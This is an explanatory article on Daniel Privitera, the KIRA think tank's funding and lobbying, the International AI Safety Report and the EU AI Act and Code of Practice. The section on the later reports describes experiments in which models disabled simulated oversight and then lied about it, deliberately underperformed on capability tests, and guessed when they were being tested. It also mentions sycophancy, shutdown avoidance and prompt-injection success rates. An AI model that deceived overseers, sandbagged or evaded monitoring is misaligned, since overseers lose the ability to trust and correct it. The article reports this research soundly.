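# Daniel Privitera: his part in the International AI Safety Report, the KIRA Center and his views on AI policy

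## Who Daniel Privitera is and what the KIRA Center does

Daniel Privitera is the founder and executive director of the KIRA Center, an AI policy think tank in Berlin. He was lead writer of the first two publications in the series now called the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned the report to get a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong with it. Privitera was also one of the thirteen experts who drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. His work matters mainly because of these two documents, since KIRA has only a handful of people and a modest budget.

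According to the disclaimer in the interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the text does not represent the views of any particular writer, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. So a sentence in the international report is weak evidence of what Privitera thinks. KIRA, by contrast, takes positions and lobbies for them, sometimes in articles he signed and sometimes in ones by his colleagues.

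### General-purpose AI

Nearly all of this work concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines as "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks". Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about chemistry. Developers build narrow AI, by contrast, for one job. KIRA's example is a car's driver assistance system.

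The wording has changed little since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include both "models" and "systems" in the definition, and add that people often adapt them to particular fields. A model is the trained program itself, while a system is the product that someone builds around one or more models. So the company that trains a model is often not the one that uses it, and lawmakers have to decide which duties each company has. When the EU was negotiating the AI Act, KIRA lobbied to make the providers of general-purpose AI, and not only the users, responsible for compliance.

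The International AI Safety Report covers only this type of AI because this type had advanced particularly fast and researchers had studied its risks less than those of other types.

### His roles since 2023

Privitera founded KIRA in 2023, and its first financial year began in March. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI safety summit and commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. The interim version came out in May 2024, when KIRA was little more than a year old. Bengio lists Privitera as lead writer in a writing group of sixteen, which means he organised and edited the text the expert authors contributed. Sören Mindermann, of the Mila institute in Montréal, was scientific lead. In total, 75 experts took part, including the advisers and the panel that governments had nominated.

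On 30 September 2024 the European Commission (2024) announced that Privitera would be a vice-chair of Working Group 3, one of the groups drafting the Code of Practice. The group covered technical risk mitigation, meaning the measures a developer can take in or around a model to make harm less likely. Bengio chaired it, and the other vice-chair was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister. According to the Commission's announcement of the opening plenary, the selection criteria gave priority to expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had a university post or were working on a doctorate. The Commission's biography of Privitera gives no field of study and is based on his two jobs, at KIRA and on the international report.

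The first full edition of the international report followed in January 2025. Its credits list Privitera under his own heading, "Lead Writer", above a writing group of 28 people that now included Philip Fox, a colleague from KIRA. The number of contributing experts had grown to 96. Several people in the credits were working on the Code at the same time. Besides Bengio and Privitera, they included Rishi Bommasani, Nuria Oliver and Marietje Schaake, who each served as chair, co-chair or vice-chair of a working group in Brussels. The group of people behind the two documents was fairly small, and Privitera was not unusual in working on both.

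He kept the post in Brussels until the Code was finished. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists him as vice-chair of Working Group 3 in March 2025. In a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The Commission received the final Code on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

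By then his part in the international report had become smaller. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list Privitera there as Special Adviser to the Chair for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant to the report team from July. Two shorter publications from autumn 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), instead list him and Mindermann in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". These titles probably describe the same work, in which the two men, who had led the 2025 edition, prepared the next one until their successors took over.

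Neither title makes him a lead writer of the 2026 report, but short biographies blur this. A speaker page from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, introduces him in the present tense as "a lead writer" of the series (*Daniel Privitera*). Clare and Prunkl were already in place when he spoke at Bitkom's AI summit in Berlin on 16 September 2025. Bitkom's *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (2025) lists his talk, on Europe's prospects in the most advanced AI, as a 20-minute keynote.

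For about five months in 2025, Privitera was advising the chair of the international report, helping to draft the Code under the same chair, and running KIRA, a think tank that was lobbying the German government. He has held the KIRA post the longest, and KIRA still named him as its managing director on 30 June 2026.

### What KIRA is

KIRA stands for "Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen", the centre for AI risks and impacts. The best evidence about the organisation is its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, a public list in which organisations that try to influence the Bundestag or the federal government declare who they are, what they want and who funds them. KIRA supplies this information itself. Its first declaration, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) of 2 January 2024, describes an organisation "newly founded" the year before, with Privitera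 as managing director and one employee, Anton Leicht, doing the lobbying.

KIRA is a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft*, a German limited company with charitable status. Founders need very little capital to set up this type of company, and its charitable status requires it to use its money for public benefit. Because KIRA is a company rather than an association, it has no members who elect a board, and it reported no income from membership fees in any year. The entries list the managing director but not the shareholders.

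KIRA has described its purpose in the same words since the first entry. It uses research, publicity and workshops to study the effects of advanced AI on society, help politicians and the public understand the technology, and bring together people from science, politics, business and civil society. Its stated aim is a future in which advanced AI systems are useful, safe and fair. Few people would object to that aim, and the concrete projects listed in the entries are more informative. In April 2024 KIRA declared one project, binding rules for general-purpose AI in the AI Act. By December 2025 it had added a German AI security institute, a state body that would study threats from AI and advise the government. By June 2026 it had added a third project, expanding Germany's computing capacity for AI. The first project was about regulating companies, and the other two are about what the German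 state should build or make easier to build.

Privitera's colleague Leicht worked as a research assistant for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022, so he came to KIRA with some knowledge of how parliament works. In October 2024 he and Privitera published an opinion article, *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024), arguing for more AI expertise in the German state. Another colleague, Fox, has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University in Berlin, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, and works on AI policy. He has stayed with the international report as Privitera's role in it has shrunk. He was one of its writers in January 2025 and one of four "core writers" in February 2026. KIRA listed him among its lobbyists in June 2026 but not in December 2025, although the credits of the 2025 report show that he had joined well before then. The register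 covers only people who lobby directly, so it is a poor guide to the total number of staff.

### Money and independence

Three entries in the Lobbyregister cover KIRA's finances, each for one financial year. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), dated 16 April 2024, covers the ten months from March 2023, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) covers 2024, and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) covers 2025. The register gives amounts in bands of €10,000, so any share calculated from them is a range. A dash in the table means KIRA did not name the donor for that year.

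| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | €70,001–80,000 | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,001–20,000 | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
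| Joel Richard | – | €40,001–50,000 | – |
| Mercator Stiftung | – | – | €10,001–20,000 |

KIRA is a very small organisation. Even in its best year, donations would have paid for only a few salaries. In 2023 it spent between €10,000 and €15,000 for each full-time lobbying post in the table, which is far too little for ordinary pay over ten months. KIRA gives no reason, but the founders may have worked partly unpaid. The number of posts dipped to 1.2 in 2024, perhaps because Privitera was lead writer that year for both the interim report and most of the work on its successor.

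Lobbying has become a larger part of KIRA's work. KIRA spent the equivalent of 27 to 36 per cent of its donations on lobbying in 2024 and 61 to 71 per cent in 2025.

The GTR Foundation's share of the donations in 2025 was also between 61 and 71 per cent (€110,001 out of €180,000 at the lowest, €120,000 out of €170,001 at the highest). The two ranges match because both amounts fall in the same band. That does not show that GTR paid for the lobbying, since KIRA records the gift as a donation to its general charitable purpose. But the figures do show that KIRA depended on GTR in 2025, whereas in 2024 GTR had given at most 29 per cent and Wiesemann was the largest donor. Donations from everyone else fell from between €100,000 and €120,000 in 2024 to between €50,000 and €70,000 in 2025, so all of KIRA's growth that year came from GTR.

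Privitera and Leicht's byline describes KIRA as independent, as do the biographies from the Commission and Tech Policy Press. The register supports this description in some respects. KIRA received no public grant above €10,000 in any of the three periods, so it did not rely on the government it was lobbying. It declared that it lobbies only on its own behalf. No AI company appears among its named donors, which is some evidence of independence because such companies are the main targets of AI regulation.

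However, KIRA only has to name a donor if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of all donations, so in 2025 someone could have given about €17,000 without being named. The three named donors together gave at least 87 per cent of that year's donations. Business income is harder to judge because the entries give neither the amount nor the customers. KIRA listed commercial activity as its second source of funds after donations for 2023 and 2024, but no longer listed it for 2025.

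The larger gap is the lack of information about GTR itself. For each of the three years, KIRA discloses the foundation's name, the donation's size band and its general purpose. The entries don't include GTR's country, founder, trustees or source of money. Readers can tell from the register that KIRA depends on this foundation, but not whose money it is or whether the people behind it have an interest in AI policy.

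## The international report: what he led and what it says about risk

The 30 countries that met at the Bletchley summit mandated the international report. According to the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Britain also agreed to provide the secretariat until the project has a permanent international home. The timetable was tight, with the interim version due for a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the full one for a summit in Paris in February 2025.

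### Who decides the text

The British government published rules for the project, titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, in February 2024. A UK government press release cites the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, as one of the models for the rules. They give most of the power to the chair, Bengio, who picks the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and has the final say on the wording. The writers draft the text with direction and advice from the senior advisers. The draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by the participating governments and international bodies. The panel meets at least twice per report, and the secretariat collects its comments and coordinates the edits. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

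So governments can comment but cannot veto. The panel of 2024 and 2025 included officials or researchers from the United States and China. The credits in Bengio and colleagues list the same countries for 2026, except the United States. The list may be incomplete, but if the United States is absent, that matters because American companies build many of the leading models.

Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the full report. Since 2025, companies and civil society groups have reviewed drafts, but the writers decide which comments to accept. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

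The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The writers have mostly kept to this, though the conclusion of the interim report comes close to breaking it with a very general recommendation. There, Bengio argues from the precautionary principle that there is an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing the risks.

The titles of Privitera and Mindermann, his counterpart on the scientific side, changed with almost every edition. The credits pages list them as follows.

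| Publication | Privitera | Mindermann | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Lead writer | Scientific Coordinator | 75 |
| First full report, January 2025 | Lead Writer | Scientific Lead | 96 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Interim Lead 2026 | Interim Lead 2026 | not given |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Special Adviser to the Chair (planning phase) | Scientific Adviser to the Chair (planning phase) | over 100 |

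Privitera was the only lead writer of the first two reports, before Clare and Prunkl took over. A lead writer can do a lot to make a text by dozens of people clear and consistent, and he probably influenced how these reports present disagreement. But nobody outside the team can tell which sentences he wrote, and under the rules he did not have the final say on any of them.

### The risks and the evidence for them

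The interim report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from wide use across society and can arise even if each system works as its developer meant it to.

The evidence for malicious use was uneven in May 2024. Scams and fake pornographic images of real people were already well documented, but the report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. It also found no strong evidence on biological weapons, because the few studies available did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. The report added that future threats were hard to rule out.

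The malfunctions with the best evidence were ordinary failures. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers began using it in their work. Its percentile was much lower under other test conditions or when compared with people who had passed on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it faced professional consequences for errors such as inaccurate citations. Bias was also well established and unsolved. The third malfunction, loss of control, was a hypothetical future in which society can no longer restrain AI systems even when they are clearly doing harm.

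The systemic risks included effects on jobs, dependence on a few companies, energy use, privacy and copyright. By one estimate, AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones, although "affect" covers both replacing a worker and helping one.

Overall, the International AI Safety Report has the most evidence for harms that are already happening and the least for those that could be largest. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can collect incident reports about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Ranking the risks by evidence therefore gives a very different order from ranking them by severity.

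The report examined the argument about loss of control in some detail. AI systems can find unintended ways to score well on a goal. Chatbots, for example, change their stated opinions to match the user's because users reward agreement. More capable systems can find more such shortcuts. In some mathematical models, an idealised agent with a goal tends to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. But most of those models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. Better training methods had also made some newer systems easier to control. Even an irreversible loss of control need not be a disaster, since computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet.

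The report then said that some experts found loss of control implausible, others found it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It did not estimate how many experts held each view, though elsewhere it called extreme scenarios of mass automation "relatively fringe" among economists. A similar remark about loss of control would have been more useful to policymakers than the list of views, but the writers may not have had the surveys to support one.

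### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The report also described disagreement about the pace of progress, with experts variously supporting the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. They interpreted past progress differently. Developers had improved their models mainly by "scaling", which means training them with more computing power ("compute") and more data. Experts disagreed about whether more scaling and some refinement would be enough for rapid progress, or whether AI needed new ideas, whose timing nobody could predict.

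Those who trusted scaling could point out that performance on broad tests had risen predictably with compute. GPT-4 first scored 42.5 per cent on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and researchers later raised its score to 84.3 per cent with better techniques. Sceptics replied that models still lacked common sense, causal reasoning and a flexible picture of the world. Test scores could also mislead, since some models' training data had included the answers. Developing the missing abilities could take many years if it required a conceptual breakthrough.

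The report extrapolated trends in the inputs to AI development. Training compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate gives a 64-fold increase (4 × 4 × 4), which fits the report's projection that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. The report also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplying the two gives an effective increase of between 120-fold and 2,000-fold. Shortages of data, chips, electricity or money could interrupt the trend. Even if it held, there was no agreed method for predicting from the increase in inputs what AI would be able to do.

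So "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" was a list of opinions that covered almost any outcome. It accurately reflected the state of the field in 2024, but was of limited use to a minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for each case.

### What the later reports changed

The definition of loss of control barely changed between editions, and all three state that the systems of their day lacked the necessary capabilities. In the 2024 report, the middle camp saw a "low-likelihood" risk. In Bengio's executive summary of the January 2025 report, it sees a "modest-likelihood" risk, and the question now concerns the next several years. The summary doesn't explain the change in wording, though it notes modest advances in relevant skills, such as programming and finding ways around human oversight.

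The 2026 report has much more experimental evidence. Bengio and colleagues break the risk of losing control into conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, they tend to use them that way, and people deploy them where they can do damage. This is an improvement because researchers can study each condition separately.

On capabilities, the report describes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about it. In other tests, models scored lower than usual on dangerous skills after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model included guesses that a task was a test, which is a problem for anyone using tests to predict behaviour in real use.

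The evidence on tendencies is older and simpler. Researchers trained an AI agent on a game in which a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a wrong goal that was consistent with its training.

None of this shows that loss of control is likely. Telling a model to succeed at all costs strongly encourages the behaviour, and models in such experiments usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. At the time, models also could not reliably copy themselves to new servers, partly because they got stuck on identity checks. But the experiments do undermine the view that such behaviour exists only in thought experiments, which was still fairly reasonable in May 2024.

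The 2025 report kept the old range for the pace of AI progress, from slow to extremely rapid. The 2026 report replaced it with four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or it could slow down. It could continue, in which case AI would handle many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. Or it could accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report still found little consensus on which was most likely, but it now had some probabilities from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong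 record of prediction.

The evidence available by late 2026 rules out the slow end of the 2024 range for the period so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The interim report mentioned this possibility in a short paragraph, and the OECD's fastest scenario centers on it.

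The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also doesn't settle the forecasters' question, which was about a tripling from an earlier baseline. Progress could still slow before 2030. But it would have been a mistake in 2024 to plan for a slowdown as by far the most likely case, as some experts advised at the time.

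The projection for compute was less accurate. The largest model of 2023 with a published figure used about 10^25 operations in training, so a 40-fold increase would mean 4 × 10^26. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. Other companies may have reached the projected range, but Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. Neither camp of 2024 was therefore quite right. Progress was fast, as the believers in scaling expected, but at Anthropic it depended less on compute than their argument suggested.

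### Criticisms of the report

One complaint is that the report makes too much of speculative dangers. The best-documented version comes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, who recorded a differing view in the interim report. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and human rights.

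The writers can reply that they state repeatedly that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that they left out the benefits because their task was to assess risks. They also give loss of control fairly limited space, about 3 of the 27 pages on risk in the interim report and 10 of about 96 in the 2025 report, or roughly a tenth in each. In 2026 the share rose to about 15 per cent (8 of 52 pages), mainly because the new edition covers fewer risks. It concentrates on "emerging risks" and drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel. That division of labour is sensible, but it moves the report further from what Seoighe asked for.

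Antonio Krüger, Germany's nominee, heads DFKI, a German AI research centre. In DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he calls the report a good and comprehensive stocktaking, though his emphasis differs too. He considers faulty AI the greatest danger, because it could gradually influence society as it becomes part of everyday life. He wants Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not to rely on regulation alone. DFKI does this kind of research, so it would stand to benefit, but the interim report's best evidence was also about everyday failures.

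The opposite worry is that a text written to find common ground among so many experts and governments will understate the danger. Bengio can overrule the panel, which gives some protection against this. A bigger problem is probably that the report relies on existing research, which lags behind the technology. In May 2024 the report found no strong evidence that AI helped with biological weapons. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The evidence on hacking changed in a similar way. By the 2026 report, an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks. The 2024 statements were accurate when they were written, but within about a year they were no longer a reason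 for reassurance.

Bengio calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may choose useless measures if they act early, or respond too late if they wait for proof. The term describes the difficulty well but leaves open which mistake is worse, and the International AI Safety Report can't go further because it isn't allowed to make recommendations.

The report also goes out of date quickly. Work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that o3 had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front, admitting that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. The report came out in time for the Paris summit, but Knott, an academic in New Zealand, notes in his slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, that it didn't inform discussion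 there as intended.

The project publishes Key Updates to keep its findings current between full reports. The first, in October 2025, dealt with capabilities and risks, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input still succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. They also found that the number of companies with a published framework for managing severe risks had more than doubled within the year, to at least 12. Without the update, policymakers would have had to wait until February 2026 for these findings.

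Even so, parts of the 2026 report were out of date within months. In a forecast it includes, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would score 75 per cent by 2030 on problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the best score at 94 per cent by September 2026. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of four years.

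## His case for strict rules on the most capable AI models

In a 2023 essay for TIME magazine, *How AI Progress Can Coexist With Safety and Democracy*, Privitera and Bengio argued that governments need not trade progress in AI against safety or democratic participation. They called their plan for pursuing all three the "Beneficial AI Roadmap". Their claim is easy to agree with in general but harder to apply when a rule would make AI safer and also cost developers money, because someone has to decide which developers pay. The EU had to make that decision in late 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act. Privitera argued for strict rules that would apply to very few models.

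### The dispute over the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. By 2023 the European Parliament also wanted duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which most people in the debate called "foundation models". *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes a tiered version of these duties proposed by the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the council of national governments. Developers of "high-impact" models would have had to test them against attacks before release and let outsiders audit them afterwards.

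At a technical meeting on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy opposed any such rules. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

Privitera took a public position two weeks later. Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, interviewed him for the news service Table.Media under the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". The introduction adds his main objection to the three governments' plan, which was that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe. (Table.Media also describes him as a PhD candidate at Oxford, a detail missing from his official biography in Brussels.)

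He therefore disagreed with both sides. He wanted binding rules, which the three governments rejected, but he wanted the strict ones to cover fewer developers than the Parliament's original plan did. His point about the United States also suited a German audience, because German ministers were defending self-regulation as good for European companies. Most of the strongest models were American, so American companies would have gained the most freedom from it.

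KIRA's lobbying was consistent with Privitera's position. According to its entry on the *AI Act* (2024) page of the Bundestag's lobby register, KIRA pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI and to impose transparency and evaluation duties on providers. After negotiators reached a compromise containing such duties in December 2023, KIRA lobbied the German government to approve it. Germany and every other member state did so in February 2024.

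That outcome is weak evidence of KIRA's influence, because far larger groups were pushing in the same direction, including creative industries that wanted to know which works developers had used for training. But the entry shows what KIRA wanted at a time when the German government's position was nearly the opposite.

### The case for self-regulation

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents describing how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add them later if companies broke the code.

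Their main argument, set out in a joint paper, was that the risk lies in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". A model that harmlessly drafts letters in one product could be dangerous in another, so on this view the law should regulate the product. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, added that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to compete at the top.

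The argument works for many ordinary risks. A bank that uses a model to assess loans is better placed than the model's developer to check whether the results are fair. The argument works less well for dangers present in every product built on the model, such as the model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The companies building those products also can't test for such dangers as well as the developer, who knows the training data and can change the model.

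The governments had a second worry that bears directly on Privitera's proposal. An earlier version of the code would have bound only the largest providers, mainly American ones, and The Decoder reported that the three governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European providers. Customers might reasonably prefer a model that had passed strict checks to one legally exempt from them. The exemption could therefore hurt the smaller companies it was meant to help, although they could avoid this by following the strict rules voluntarily.

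European developers were more concerned about costs. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared excessive regulation, and *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) suggests that the governments were protecting them. Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who led its lobbying, had been the French minister for the digital economy until the year before. These connections make the suspicion plausible but don't show that the argument was wrong.

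The German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 mostly small companies, made the industry's case most fully. It warned that compliance costs and the forced disclosure of trade secrets could put European developers at a disadvantage. It also opposed sorting models by the computing power used to train them, calling this impractical and inflexible. But many of its members built products on other companies' models, and without good documentation they would face legal liability for flaws they could not see. The association therefore supported a short, clearly defined list of duties for model developers, which was closer to KIRA's position than to a simple demand for self-regulation.

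Bareis makes the same point about liability more forcefully, arguing that the governments' plan would have moved compliance costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. His claim that the plan had no external check or sanctions is less fair, because the joint paper allowed for the possibility of both. The law professor Philipp Hacker made a better objection at a Science Media Center briefing (2023). He pointed out that a company can leave a voluntary code whenever it wants, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk, and that regulators then have no leverage over the company.

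At another Science Media Center briefing (2024), Hacker said that developers of large models could bear the compliance costs, but that small firms would find them a real hurdle. If he is right, that partly answers the worry about burdens and supports limiting the strict rules to the strongest models. Training such a model is already so expensive that testing it adds comparatively little to the cost.

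### Where the Act draws the line

The Act that came out of the December compromise sets two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This is close to what Privitera had asked for, with strict rules for a small group and lighter ones for the rest.

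Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the upper group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) and the size and quality of its training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

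A provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it doesn't belong there. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the provider has to base this argument on the model's capabilities. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case. The provider must show that a model above it is not among the strongest, while the Commission usually has to notice a model below it first.

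Training compute was an attractive test because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It also worked well at first. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found in July 2025 that the compute threshold covered every leading model at the time.

It has since become a worse guide, because developers have learned to get more from the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. All of them may still exceed the EU's threshold, but most do so by less than a factor of ten.

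By a rough calculation, that margin could disappear within two years. Suppose a model of 2026 took 10^26 operations. At a sixfold gain per year, another developer could match it with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2027 and about 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028, well below the threshold. The real rate could be slower, and gains measured on the largest models may not carry over fully to smaller ones. But even at half that rate, threefold a year, the figure would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 by 2028, almost at the threshold.

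How much this matters depends on the purpose of the line. If it is meant to regulate whichever models are the strongest at any time, 10^25 probably still works, since the leaders will keep using a lot of compute. A model that matches the leaders of two years earlier would no longer be among the strongest. If the line is meant to control dangerous abilities, it works less well every year, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear.

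Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders are unlikely to do better with obscure models, so the Commission depends on providers to report their compute honestly.

The German AI Association was right that a fixed number is inflexible, but that is a reason to improve the test, not to abolish the upper group. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, though the number was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Lowering it would cover many weak models along with the capable ones trained with less compute. A test based mainly on measured capabilities would fit Privitera's principle better, but developers could apply it only after training.

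### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act states the additional duties in a few sentences and leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Privitera was one of the nine people who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and his name is on the title page of the final text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). His working group covered technical risk mitigation, which corresponds most closely to the chapter's commitments on safety and security measures, but the nine signed the chapter together and nobody has published who wrote which parts.

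The drafters could not simply write what they wanted. Oliver and colleagues count 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. By the third draft the chairs had dropped fixed performance indicators, which would have given regulators something simple to check. They wrote the chapter assuming that it would cover very few companies and models.

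A company that signs the chapter commits to the following process.

1. It writes a "framework" that describes how it will manage severe risks. The framework sets out levels of risk, what the company will do when a model reaches each level, and when it expects a model to pass the highest level reached so far. The company must finalise it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model and two weeks before release. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
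2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also has to look for others and work out scenarios for each risk it finds.
3. It analyses each risk. This involves collecting outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
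4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by the criteria in its own framework.
5. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the second step.

The company has to complete the full process at least once before release and report the results to the AI Office. It also runs lighter tests during development, monitors the model once people are using it, and tracks serious incidents. It reviews the framework at least every twelve months after release, or earlier if there is reason to think it no longer works.

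The fourth step is the weakest because the company chooses the standard for judging its own model, and a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. The chapter limits this by requiring a written justification that the AI Office can read, and by holding companies to the "state of the art", so that one with much laxer criteria than its competitors would stand out. These requirements don't protect against all the companies lowering their standards together.

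Even so, CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Many leading companies had already published frameworks, but they could rewrite them whenever they liked and did not have to explain themselves to a regulator.

### Who signed and who refused

In August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* listed Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic also signed. According to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Musk's xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. As of March 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

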